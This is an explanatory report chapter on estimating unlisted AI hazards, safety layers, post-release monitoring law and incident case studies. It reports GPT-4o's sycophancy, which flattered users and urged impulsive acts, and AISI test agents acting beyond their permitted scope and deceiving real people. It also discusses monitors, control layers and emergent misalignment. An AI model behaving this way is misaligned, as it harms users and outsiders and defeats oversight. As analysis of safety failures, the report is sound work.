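To estimate how many deer live in a forest, biologists catch some, mark them, release them and later catch a second group. If half the marked deer turn up in the second catch, that catch probably contains about half of all the deer. *Capture and recapture* works the same way for hazards. Suppose two teams analyse the note-writing tool separately. The first lists 40 hazards, the second lists 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so if it also found half of all hazards, there are 60:

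total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The teams listed 50 different hazards between them, so about 10 are on neither list.

This assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. In practice, some hazards are harder to find than others. The vendor would see the same three numbers in the following case.

| Hazards | Total | First team finds | Second team finds | Both find | Neither finds |
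|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 24 | 20 | 18 | 15 | 1 |
| Subtle | 48 | 20 | 12 | 5 | 21 |
| All | 72 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 22 |

The vendor would still estimate that 10 hazards are missing, but the true number is 22, and 21 of those are subtle. Similar training makes the problem worse, because the same hazards are then obvious to both teams. If nobody on either team has worked with an interpreter, both may miss every hazard of interpreted consultations, and the estimate will not change.

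The formula suggests that the two British defence contractors whose lists an auditor compared were missing about 12 hazards halfway through and only one by the end. But the estimate would also be low if both contractors had overlooked the same hazards, and the formula fits this case only loosely because their designs differed.

The estimate can also be too high. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, give two reasons. False entries lengthen a list without adding to the overlap. If 6 of the second team's 30 hazards are not real, the estimated total should be 48, not 60. The overlap also shrinks if the teams look for different things, as a team of doctors and a team of programmers might.

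*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, by Briand, El Emam and colleagues, tested such estimates on requirements documents with a known number of defects. Software professionals at NASA had inspected the documents in 1994 and 1995, and the researchers grouped these inspectors into simulated teams of various sizes. Most estimates were too low. With three inspectors, even the best formula was typically off by more than 27%. With four or five, formulas that allow for some defects being harder to find were typically off by 5–16%. A vendor's estimate of "about 10 missing" from only two lists is therefore likely to be too low.

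Language models tend to make the same mistakes, which could be a problem if they are used to add more lists cheaply. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one set of questions, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters. Neither study measured missed hazards, but if models also overlook the same hazards, their lists will agree and the estimate will be far too low.

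Pooling the models' lists may still help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. One model's suggestion is enough to put a hazard on the list, as long as somebody then removes the false suggestions.

### Counting the failures seen once

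A single team can instead count the kinds of failure it has seen exactly once. Suppose the vendor has 1,000 test consultations, and 18 kinds of failure each appear in only one of them. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next consultation will show a new kind of failure is 18 / 1,000, or 1.8%.

The reason is that 18 of the 1,000 consultations each show a kind of failure that the other 999 do not, assuming that no consultation contains two of these failures. A consultation picked at random from the 1,000 therefore has a 1.8% chance of showing a kind of failure absent from the rest. The next consultation is in almost the same position, so it has about the same chance of showing something new. According to *STADS* (2018), Alan Turing developed the estimators while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War.

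Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, recommends that testers use this estimate when deciding whether to stop testing. The paper describes a company whose automated testing tool helps certify medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much testing was enough, so individual security researchers decided mostly from experience.

Böhme also gives formulas for estimating what further testing would achieve. If 6 kinds of failure appeared exactly twice, the estimated number of kinds not yet seen is 18² / (2 × 6) = 27. Another 1,000 consultations should reveal about 13 of them and cut the chance of a new kind from 1.8% to about 0.9%.

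The vendor should treat these figures, including the 1.8%, as rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a mathematical guarantee that, at 95% confidence, the estimate from 1,000 sessions is within about 16 percentage points of the true value. That margin covers the worst case across every possible pattern of failures, and the actual error is often much smaller.

The test consultations must also be an independent, random sample of real ones. Red teamers deliberately break this condition when they follow up a promising lead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a red team's results depend on its members, its instructions and the tools the model under test can use, and that a search can find nothing even when the risks are high. As Böhme points out, the estimate also covers only failures the tester can recognise. It also depends on how testers sort those failures.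 A tester who counts a dropped "not" as a separate kind of failure for each drug will record more kinds that appear only once, and so get a higher estimate.

### The Blind-Spot Mass paper

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, apply the Good–Turing idea to the data behind machine-learning models. They divide the situations a model may meet into *states*, such as climbing stairs with a motion sensor at a certain tilt. The *blind-spot mass* is the probability that a situation in real use belongs to a state with fewer than τ examples in the data:

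B(τ) = the sum of P(x) over all states x with fewer than τ examples

P(x) is the probability of encountering state x. When τ = 1, the sum covers only states with no examples, and Good–Turing estimates this sum. A higher threshold adds states with too few examples for the model to be reliable.

Pal and colleagues used 1,674 short recordings of 12 activities from wrist-worn sensors, 1,533 recordings of two people from a public dataset, and records of 275 hospital admissions. They defined the state of each admission as the first four digits of its main diagnosis code. With a threshold of five examples, the blind-spot mass was about 95% for both the wrist sensors and the admissions. They conclude that thin coverage is a general feature of machine learning in use.

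The evidence is too weak for such a broad conclusion, because the result depends on how finely the researchers divide the states. The public dataset had 14 states when they distinguished only activities and 78 when they added the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, and the blind-spot mass rose even though the recordings were the same. The 95% for the wrist-sensor data came from dividing the states more finely still. For the hospital, 95% means 261 of the 275 admissions had a diagnosis code that appeared fewer than five times, which is unsurprising in such a small sample.

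Pal and colleagues used each state's share of the data as its probability, so these results are not Good–Turing estimates, despite the paper's title. A state with no examples gets a probability of zero, and with τ = 1 the calculated blind-spot mass would always be zero. The 95% therefore covers only states that are rare in the data, not states missing from it. A model may also do well in a rare state if that state resembles common ones.

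The method is more useful for deciding where to collect data. The wrist-sensor dataset had 307 recordings of walking but only 122 each of forward and backward falls, even though missing a fall is much more serious than missing a walk. Pal and colleagues suggest weighting each state by its consequences, and in their example a fall counts five times as much as walking.

### What the estimates leave out

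Such weights are possible only for states that somebody has named. Capture and recapture might suggest that ten hazards are missing, but it doesn't measure their severity. All ten could be minor, such as misspellings of a clinic's name, or one could kill patients. The 1.8% chance of a new kind of failure doesn't measure severity either. The vendor could assume that missing hazards are about as severe as listed ones, but it has no way to check this.

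The estimates can also go out of date. Koopman (2025) warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that any software update or change in a vehicle's surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. If the hospital starts using the note-writing tool in its emergency department, the 1,000 outpatient consultations no longer represent real use, even though the software is the same.

### Heavy tails

Situations that are each very rare can still make up much of the total risk if there are enough of them, a pattern called a *heavy tail*. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) explains the difficulty with two imaginary cases. In both, a driverless car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles, and its developer fixes every problem seen in a billion miles of testing.

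| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind occurs | Every 100 million miles | Every 100 billion miles |
| The test reveals | Each kind about 10 times | About 1% of the kinds |
| After the fixes, a surprise occurs | Very rarely, with luck | Every 1.01 million miles |

The developer sees about 1,000 surprises in either case, so it cannot tell from the failure rate alone which case it is in. Good–Turing estimation can help because it uses the number of kinds seen exactly once. That number will be close to zero if there are 100 kinds of surprise, but about 990 if there are 100,000, a sign that new kinds will keep appearing at almost the same rate.

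Koopman's numbers are invented, and the slides put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". One fix may also remove several kinds of surprise. Koopman's team found that a vision system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its developers had not trained it on rain or construction zones. Better training data might help it see both children in raincoats and road workers. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes tools that use generative AI to find and fix rare failures. But if there were 100,000 equally common kinds of surprise, a developer would have to fix 50,000 of them to halve the danger.

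Many surprises are also unusual combinations of ordinary things. A person holding the pole of a stop sign may be a pedestrian waiting to cross, or a road worker about to turn the sign to "slow". Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, argues that there are too many such cases to collect and that retraining a system on a known case does not always work. He thinks developers are easily a decade away from catching enough of them to make the remaining risk acceptable, if that is possible at all. The earlier post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a vehicle also needs to detect when it has met a surprise, so that it can stay safe without recognising what it is.

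### Protection without naming the hazard

Engineers have long guarded against accidents whose causes they could not list. A dead man's handle stops a train when the driver lets go, whether the driver has fallen asleep or had a heart attack. In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) collected 24 principles and sorted them into four groups, which are inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. They argue that important aspects of these methods are easier to understand when risk is distinguished from uncertainty. Five measures of this kind suit AI systems, and each has a drawback.

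| Measure | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety margin | A car keeps twice the distance that its software calculates it needs | Slower traffic |
| Narrow operating conditions | The hospital uses the note-writing tool only for consultations without an interpreter | Other patients lose the benefit, and staff must enforce the rule |
| Independent layers | A separate program caps the shop's daily refunds | Another program to maintain, and some valid refunds wait |
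| Gradual release | The vendor starts with 5% of hospitals | Benefits come later, and rare failures take longer to appear |
| Ability to withdraw | Doctors can return to typing notes at any time | The hospital has to keep the old method working |

A bridge with a *safety factor* of 2 can carry twice its greatest expected load. Hansson explains that engineers intend such factors to cover human error and unknown types of failure as well as heavier loads. The margin works because extra strength helps against extra load from any source. AI systems rarely have a single property that, like strength, protects against many kinds of failure. For example, halving the number of missed allergies does nothing for patients who need an interpreter. Margins work better on quantities that limit harm directly, such as distance, speed or money. Users can also use up a margin. Some drivers with better brakes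 have driven faster or braked later.

Extra layers can do far more, but only if they fail independently. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases, but if they always coincide, the ten techniques are no better than one. If even one situation in a hundred defeats all ten, the combined failure rate cannot fall below 1%.

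Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three techniques, all of which fit today's usual training methods, shared almost every weakness, including emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training. Techniques with fewer shared weaknesses tended to reduce performance more or need more human labour than these three. The comparison rests on Dung and Mai's own judgement, which they call exploratory, but it is a good reason to ask what could defeat every layer of protection at once, rather than only counting the layers.

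A layer that works differently from the main system is less likely to share its weaknesses. Koopman recommends pairing a machine-learning program with a simple conventional one that keeps it within safe limits. To keep the checker simple, engineers draw the limits tighter than necessary, so it also blocks some harmless actions. In the shop, a £5,000 daily cap would limit losses from double refunds even if nobody had thought of them. It would not stop the agent from reading out a customer's address, because the checker enforces only the limits somebody has chosen. A second language model could check more kinds of behaviour, but Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models, partly because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

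People can be a layer too, such as the remote assistants robotaxi companies employ to help when a car's driving system is uncertain. Koopman points out that this works only if the car detects that it needs help, and machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The assistant then has to understand the scene, have the time and the controls to act, and make the right decision. A power cut could also trigger requests from many cars at once.

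Gradual release limits how many people an unknown hazard can hurt before anyone notices it. Suppose hospitals hold a million consultations a month, and garbled interpretation causes 20 serious errors per million. If the vendor needs three months to notice, a full release leads to 60 errors and a 5% release leads to three. But three errors are harder to recognise as a pattern, so the smaller release may need to last longer. The vendor will also miss this hazard during the smaller release if the first hospitals have no patients who need interpreters.

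Noticing a hazard helps little if nobody can switch the system off safely. Doctors who have stopped typing notes because an AI system writes them may be slow to start again, and a robotaxi that stops in the road can block a fire engine. A company that has published its model's weights cannot withdraw the model, because anyone can run a copy.

### Duties towards unknown risks

Defenders of the known-risk definition can argue that nobody can mitigate a hazard that nobody can name, so requiring it would be unfair. Hansson raises a similar doubt about holding designers responsible for uses they could not foresee, but adds that designers can often solve problems that users cannot.

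European law partly accepts the defence. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lets a manufacturer avoid liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under the manufacturer's control. The new rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). The defence does not cover risks that a company merely left off its list, so the note-writing vendor could hardly use it if interpreters had been complaining for months. Member states may also withhold the defence in some cases, which makes the manufacturer pay for harm it could not have foreseen, without implying that it should have prevented that harm.

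The argument is sound, but it rules out only a duty to fix the particular hazard. A regulator can still require the vendor to search in specified ways, report how many failures appeared only once, keep safety margins, release the tool in stages, monitor it and be able to withdraw it. An inspector can check these measures without knowing which hazard they will catch.

These duties have no natural upper limit. With a known hazard, the vendor can stop once the residual risk meets the acceptance criterion. When the vendor is searching for unknown hazards, a second thousand consultations would cut the estimated chance of a new kind of failure to 0.9%, a third thousand would cut it to about 0.5%, and there would always be more to do. The vendor could stop when further testing costs more than the harm it would prevent, but to judge this it needs to know how severe the undiscovered hazards are. Hansson's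 case for lifeboats has the same problem, since the possibility of an error in the calculations could also justify a second set of boats. Longer testing may also harm patients by delaying a useful tool. Dung and Mai add that higher safety costs give developers a stronger incentive to skip safety measures.

In practice, somebody has to choose a limit. For structures, the German railway engineer Wöhler did this in the 1860s when he recommended a safety factor of 2 for tension. A regulator could require a longer search for unknown risks and a slower release for a tool that will serve millions of patients than for one in a single clinic. But engineers have had more than 150 years to refine their safety factors, and AI regulators have no comparable experience. A fixed number can also become one more item on a checklist, because a vendor that has to test 1,000 consultations could choose easy ones.

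## What use after release reveals

However long a vendor looks for risks before release, customers will soon use the product in situations its testers never tried. The vendor learns from that use through monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from NIST, the American standards agency, gives three reasons for it. Developers need to confirm that a system works as expected in real conditions, track unforeseen outputs and find unexpected consequences of using the system in new settings. The report draws on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025. It found wide agreement that monitoring is necessary, but tested methods and even common terms are still scarce.

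### From a signal to an entry in the log

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six kinds. The examples show what the vendor of the note-writing tool might collect for each.

| Kind of monitoring | What the vendor could watch |
|---|---|
| Functionality | How often doctors correct a draft, and what they change |
| Operations | Outages and notes that arrive late |
| Human factors | How often doctors dismiss the allergy warning |
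| Security | Attempts to obtain other patients' recordings |
| Compliance | Whether hospitals use the tool only where the rules allow it |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether doctors miss more diagnoses after a hospital adopts the tool |

Most of these signals depend on somebody noticing a problem. If a doctor signs a note without noticing that the word "not" is missing, nobody corrects it, and the note looks good in the vendor's data.

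Averages can hide a problem even when doctors notice it. Suppose doctors correct 1% of ordinary notes but 10% of notes from interpreted consultations, which make up 2% of all notes. The overall correction rate is then 1.18%, and few vendors would investigate a figure so close to the usual 1%. Splitting the figures by type of consultation would reveal the difference, but only if someone had recorded whether an interpreter was present. Staff could instead compare a random sample of notes with the recordings, which is slower but doesn't require that record.

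The vendor also has to decide what will trigger an investigation. One death should be enough. For minor complaints, which arrive all the time, the trigger is usually a number. If a hospital normally makes four complaints a month and the vendor investigates at nine, chance alone will cause a false alarm about once in four years. If the true rate doubles to eight a month, the vendor will take about two and a half months on average to notice. A lower trigger would catch the change sooner but cause more false alarms. Even with the trigger at nine, a vendor that watches twenty such hospitals will get a false alarm about every ten weeks.

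When an investigation confirms a new hazard, the vendor enters it in the log, as it would a hazard found before release. But patients are already exposed, so the vendor may have to warn hospitals or restrict the tool before it understands the cause. It should also search old notes for patients the hazard has already harmed. Anthropic searched its old transcripts in this way after its cybersecurity incidents. All four incidents came from exercises built by the same outside partner, and investigators can use a shared factor like that to decide where to look next.

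The new entry can also overturn earlier conclusions. If monitoring shows that garbled interpretation causes 20 serious errors per million consultations, and the safety case allowed for only 10 per million from all causes, the vendor can no longer rely on that safety case and has to reconsider the release itself.

Monitoring can begin before a system's public release. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before its own staff could use it widely as an agent. The most concerning behaviour appeared only after that review, in monitored internal use. A day is too short to test the long network tasks that worried the company most.

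One obstacle is that the evidence may be split among several organisations. The hospital knows what happened to the patient, the vendor has the note, and the developer of the underlying model may see neither. Rao and colleagues list poor sharing of information about data, model components and incidents among the problems that affect every kind of monitoring.

### What the law requires

Article 72 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. Under the current text, published on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* page, a provider must "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on performance throughout the system's lifetime, so waiting for complaints would not be enough. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks and, where relevant, cover how the system interacts with other AI systems.

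Each provider must write a monitoring plan. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for it, three months before the duties begin to apply to uses such as hiring. Makers of medical devices and other products that already have a monitoring plan under EU law can add the AI requirements to that plan if the protection is equivalent.

The data collected under Article 72 must allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act's requirements. These include the risk management duties in Article 9, so a hazard found in use should go back into that process. But Article 72 does not explicitly require providers to look for new kinds of harm. Unless the Commission's template requires more, a provider could write a plan that tracks only accuracy and the hazards already on its list. Providers also do not have to collect sensitive operational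 data from law-enforcement agencies, so they may learn little about how their systems fail in police work.

California and New York have set deadlines for reporting incidents that involve the most capable models. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it, according to the text on the legal database Counsel Stack. New York's law gives 72 hours. Pozza, Scott and White list this among the law's marked differences from California's in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

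Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72-hour limit for reporting an incident starts when the developer determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so, so a company can't gain time by leaving its investigation unfinished. In both states, the developer has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

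Few events count as critical safety incidents. New York's definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by theft of or tampering with its weights. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The definition does not cover minor harm to many people, such as slightly worse advice from a chatbot.

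Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 was too narrow to cover a hack by OpenAI's agents in 2026. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, calls this a mistake.

Members of the public can also report incidents, through a portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. They will learn little from other people's reports, because California and New York exempt these from public-records laws. The states will instead publish anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. The UN's new rules will also introduce in-service reporting for automated driving, where researchers already have far better data than they do for chatbots.

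### Driverless cars and human drivers

The newest comparison of driverless cars with human drivers comes from Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, and covers its own fleet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five areas without a human driver. Waymo estimates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, a difference of 841 crashes. It also estimates that they had 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, about 3 instead of 58.

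The reduction varies greatly by crash type. The figures below cover crashes in which anyone was reported hurt, whoever was at fault.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
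| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

In this breakdown, Waymo's injury crashes with pedestrians have fallen by more than its total. This addresses one of Koopman and Widen's worries, that a lower total could hide greater danger to pedestrians. Rear-end crashes improved least and now make up nearly half of the company's injury crashes. The counts include crashes regardless of fault, so they don't show how often another driver ran into a Waymo car.

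The result also depends on which human drivers Waymo chose for comparison. It used everyone who drives passenger vehicles on similar roads in the same areas, excluding motorways, and adjusted for the districts where its cars spend most time. Location matters because the human rate of injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's own rates in the two cities are similar, so its rate is 90% below the human one in San Francisco but 71% below it in Phoenix. Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because nobody records human mileage by the hour in enough detail.

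An average driver is also an easier standard to meet than the "competent and careful" driver in the UN rules. Waymo has compared its cars with an attentive, sober driver in other research. It cannot make that comparison with crash rates, because nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

Human drivers' crashes are under-reported more than robotaxi crashes. American robotaxi companies must report even minor contact, while the national road safety agency estimates that drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo therefore scales up the human figure for injury crashes. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%, so the finding that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes does not depend on it. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse on those measures than they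 are.

Waymo's staff developed the method and published it, with peer review, in Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a study of 56.7 million miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, provides an outside check. For *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS researchers reviewed reports of 736 crashes on public roads between 2021 and 2024 in which an automated system was driving, and judged that a person would probably have reported only 22% of them to the police.

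On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same places. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's figure. Agreement from researchers outside the company is reassuring, but both teams relied on the crash reports companies submit and on Waymo's count of its own miles. The IIHS result was weaker in some cities. Waymo's cars had 35% fewer crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

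The IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because companies don't have to disclose how far their cars drive. It counted 50 comparable crashes by Cruise, then a rival robotaxi company, and 10 by Zoox. Those counts can't be judged without the mileage, since 50 crashes would be a good record over 100 million miles but a terrible one over one million.

Researchers can learn little about deaths from even the best of these data. At the national death rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over Waymo's whole distance, too few for a useful comparison. The data also leave out anything that is not a crash, such as a robotaxi blocking a fire engine, and any crash to which the car contributed without being touched. Researchers can therefore use this method to measure the listed harm very well and still learn nothing about other harms.

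### Recalls of AI medical devices

For medical devices, the usual measure is the *recall*, in which a manufacturer corrects or withdraws a faulty product. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026) tracks 903 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised between 1995 and August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, or 4.8%. Half of these recalls came within 458 days of authorisation.

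In August 2025, MedTech Dive reported on an earlier study of 950 devices authorised up to November 2024. The study linked 60 of them (6.3%) to 182 recall events. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, followed by delay or loss of function. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that many faults show up soon after doctors start using a device.

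Both teams asked whether devices with less clinical evidence are recalled more often. Tinglong Dai, who led the earlier study, said that the "vast majority" of the recalled devices had not been through clinical trials. Most AI devices reach the American market without a trial, so this alone doesn't show that such devices are recalled more often. Ren and colleagues estimated that missing information about clinical studies raised the recall rate by 39%, but the plausible range ran from a 16% reduction to a 252% increase, so their conclusion that missing evidence is associated with recalls is tentative. They estimated a larger effect for incorrect use by staff, which roughly tripled the rate, but the plausible range for that estimate also included no effect, though only barely.

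Both studies divide by the number of devices, but a hospital would rather know the number of patients harmed per scan. A program that reads five million scans a year counts the same as one that reads five thousand, and a program that nobody uses will never be recalled. Devices authorised shortly before a study ended also had little time to fail, so the simple percentages understate how many will eventually be recalled.

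A recall also requires someone to notice the fault, connect it to the device and report it. That is easy when a screen goes blank. If software misses a small tumour, the doctor may miss it too, and when the cancer appears two years later, it may not occur to anyone to check the software. Road safety researchers can estimate how many crashes go unreported by comparing police records with surveys and insurance claims, but the recall studies contain no similar correction for missed diagnoses. A low recall rate can therefore mean that devices are safe or that manufacturers are not looking for faults. A company that monitors its product carefully may also recall it more often than a careless competitor.

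### GPT-4o: a known risk without a release test

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it excessively agreeable. Researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which could be dangerous for someone with poor mental health.

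The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran its standard tests, had experts talk to the model and tried it on a small number of users. The test results looked good and the users liked the model. Some experts said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company decided that the positive results outweighed their impression. The users' approval was poor evidence about whether the model was too flattering, since people may rate a model highly because it flatters them. User ratings had probably helped to cause the problem, and OpenAI also relied partly on users' approval when it decided that the update was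 ready.

OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. Being able to withdraw the update limited the harm, but OpenAI had released it too quickly to limit how many people saw it. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

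OpenAI's staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, the company's published rules for its models discouraged it, and some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots. But new versions did not have to pass a test for sycophancy. OpenAI then began adding such tests to its release process, and committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when the only evidence is testers' judgement.

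### Cruise: a mitigation that depended on a correct reading of the crash

A robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another vehicle had struck her. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine the company's conduct and the engineering firm Exponent to examine the car, and published their findings in January 2024.

Exponent found that when the robotaxi hit the woman on 2 October 2023, its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car was designed to pull out of traffic after a side impact, so it moved forward about 20 feet with her underneath, reaching 7.7 miles per hour, although her legs were in view of one of its cameras. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

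California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise's staff had played regulators a video of the crash without pointing out that the car had dragged the woman, and Quinn Emanuel found that connection problems probably prevented some regulators from seeing that part. The law firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, recalled 950 cars to update their software and later paid penalties to state and federal authorities. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

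Cruise's engineers evidently knew that moving after a collision could be dangerous, because they had programmed the car to stay still after some collisions and to move after others. Their mitigation depended on the software recognising the type of collision, and this time it did not. It is less clear how thoroughly Cruise had tested that recognition with a person under the car. In its recall notice, the company estimated that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ordinary test driving could easily miss an event that rare, which is a reason to test it in a staged scenario.

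### The July 2026 incident: an accepted risk that had grown

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity test in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Nobody had released the agents to the public in that configuration, but they had live internet access, which exposed outsiders much as a release would.

The planners had foreseen some risk in internet access but allowed it so they could measure the models' abilities realistically, and because they had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models. AISI acknowledges that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. It had not anticipated that agents would use the access to target real people. It also had not specifically instructed the agents not to do this, because earlier experience had not shown that models with alignment training needed such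 an instruction.

General security monitoring detected unusual data leaving the system, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI had no live monitoring of the agents' actions. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American (*AI agents went rogue again*) that several otherwise different incidents at AISI and AI companies shared this failure. AISI is now introducing live monitoring, and its staff will have to justify internet access for each test.

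The list therefore included the general risk, with an outdated rating, but not the specific harm. AISI writes that this kind of deception, as a by-product of pursuing a task, had until recently been "largely theoretical", so researchers had at least imagined it.

### Where "unlisted" ends and "unknown" begins

Whether each of these hazards was unknown depends on how broadly one describes it.

| Case | Broad description, already familiar | Narrow description, apparently new |
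|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | A model flatters its users | Several changes that look harmless separately make it flatter them more |
| Cruise | A car moves after a crash when it should stay still | The car mistakes hitting a pedestrian for a side impact |
| AISI | Agents with internet access act outside the test | Agents try to deceive real people in order to finish a task |

A company defending itself in court will prefer the narrow description to the broad one that the plaintiff favours. It is fairer to ask whether a mitigation for the broad hazard would have worked without knowledge of the details. A release test for sycophancy can detect it whichever training change caused it. A robotaxi can be required to stay put after any contact with a person until someone has checked around it. That rule doesn't require the software to classify the impact, although it still has to detect the person. Live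 monitoring can stop an agent that contacts strangers, whatever the reason. In all three cases the organisation could have reduced the risk without predicting the exact chain of events, so none of them is a good example of an unpreventable harm.

Hindsight makes this judgement look easier than it was. Testers may feel that something is off about many updates that turn out well, but nobody publishes an account of those, and the feeling looked like an important warning only after GPT-4o's bad launch. If testers raised vague doubts before nine out of ten good launches, a company that held back every update they doubted would release very little. To learn how much weight such warnings deserve, OpenAI would have to record them before every launch and compare them with what happened afterwards.

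For the same reason, these cases cannot show how often releases go wrong. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, but one known bad update among five does not establish a failure rate of 20%. The April update is well known because it failed, and the others may have had faults that nobody noticed. AISI does report the total number of runs, and agents went beyond their permitted scope in 10 of 122, or about 8%. That rate applies only to a particular mix of models on a difficult task, and the runs were not independent, because some agents used what others had left behind.

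The three cases do not show that most harmful hazards are known in advance, even though each hazard was partly known beforehand. Each case led to a public account, and people who investigate a failure look for earlier warnings. Such a collection leaves out hazards that harm people without anyone noticing, and these are more likely to be ones nobody had thought of.

To measure the share properly, researchers would have to start with every system released in a given period, including those with no reported problems. They would obtain each developer's list of hazards as it stood on the release date, follow all the systems for the same length of time and check whether each serious hazard that emerged had been on the list. The recall studies do part of this. They begin with all the authorised AI devices they could identify, but they do not compare the causes of recalls with the manufacturers'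 risk management files. Regulators can ask to see those files, so they could make the comparison themselves or let researchers do it in confidence.

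## Outside review, audit and certification

Regulators can demand a vendor's risk management file, but most hospitals cannot, and few have staff who could judge it. Hospitals therefore rely on outside reviewers to check the vendor's work. The word "audit" covers several different checks, and a vendor that passes one may fail another.

### Four kinds of check

| Check | Question | Example | What a hospital learns from a pass |
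|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of a management system | Does the organisation follow its process? | ISO/IEC 42001 | The vendor reviews risks regularly and keeps records |
| Conformity assessment | Does the product meet stated requirements? | The EU AI Act's procedures for high-risk systems | The tool and its documents meet the Act's requirements |
| Technical evaluation | How does the system behave? | New York City's audits of hiring tools | How often the tool made certain errors in a test |
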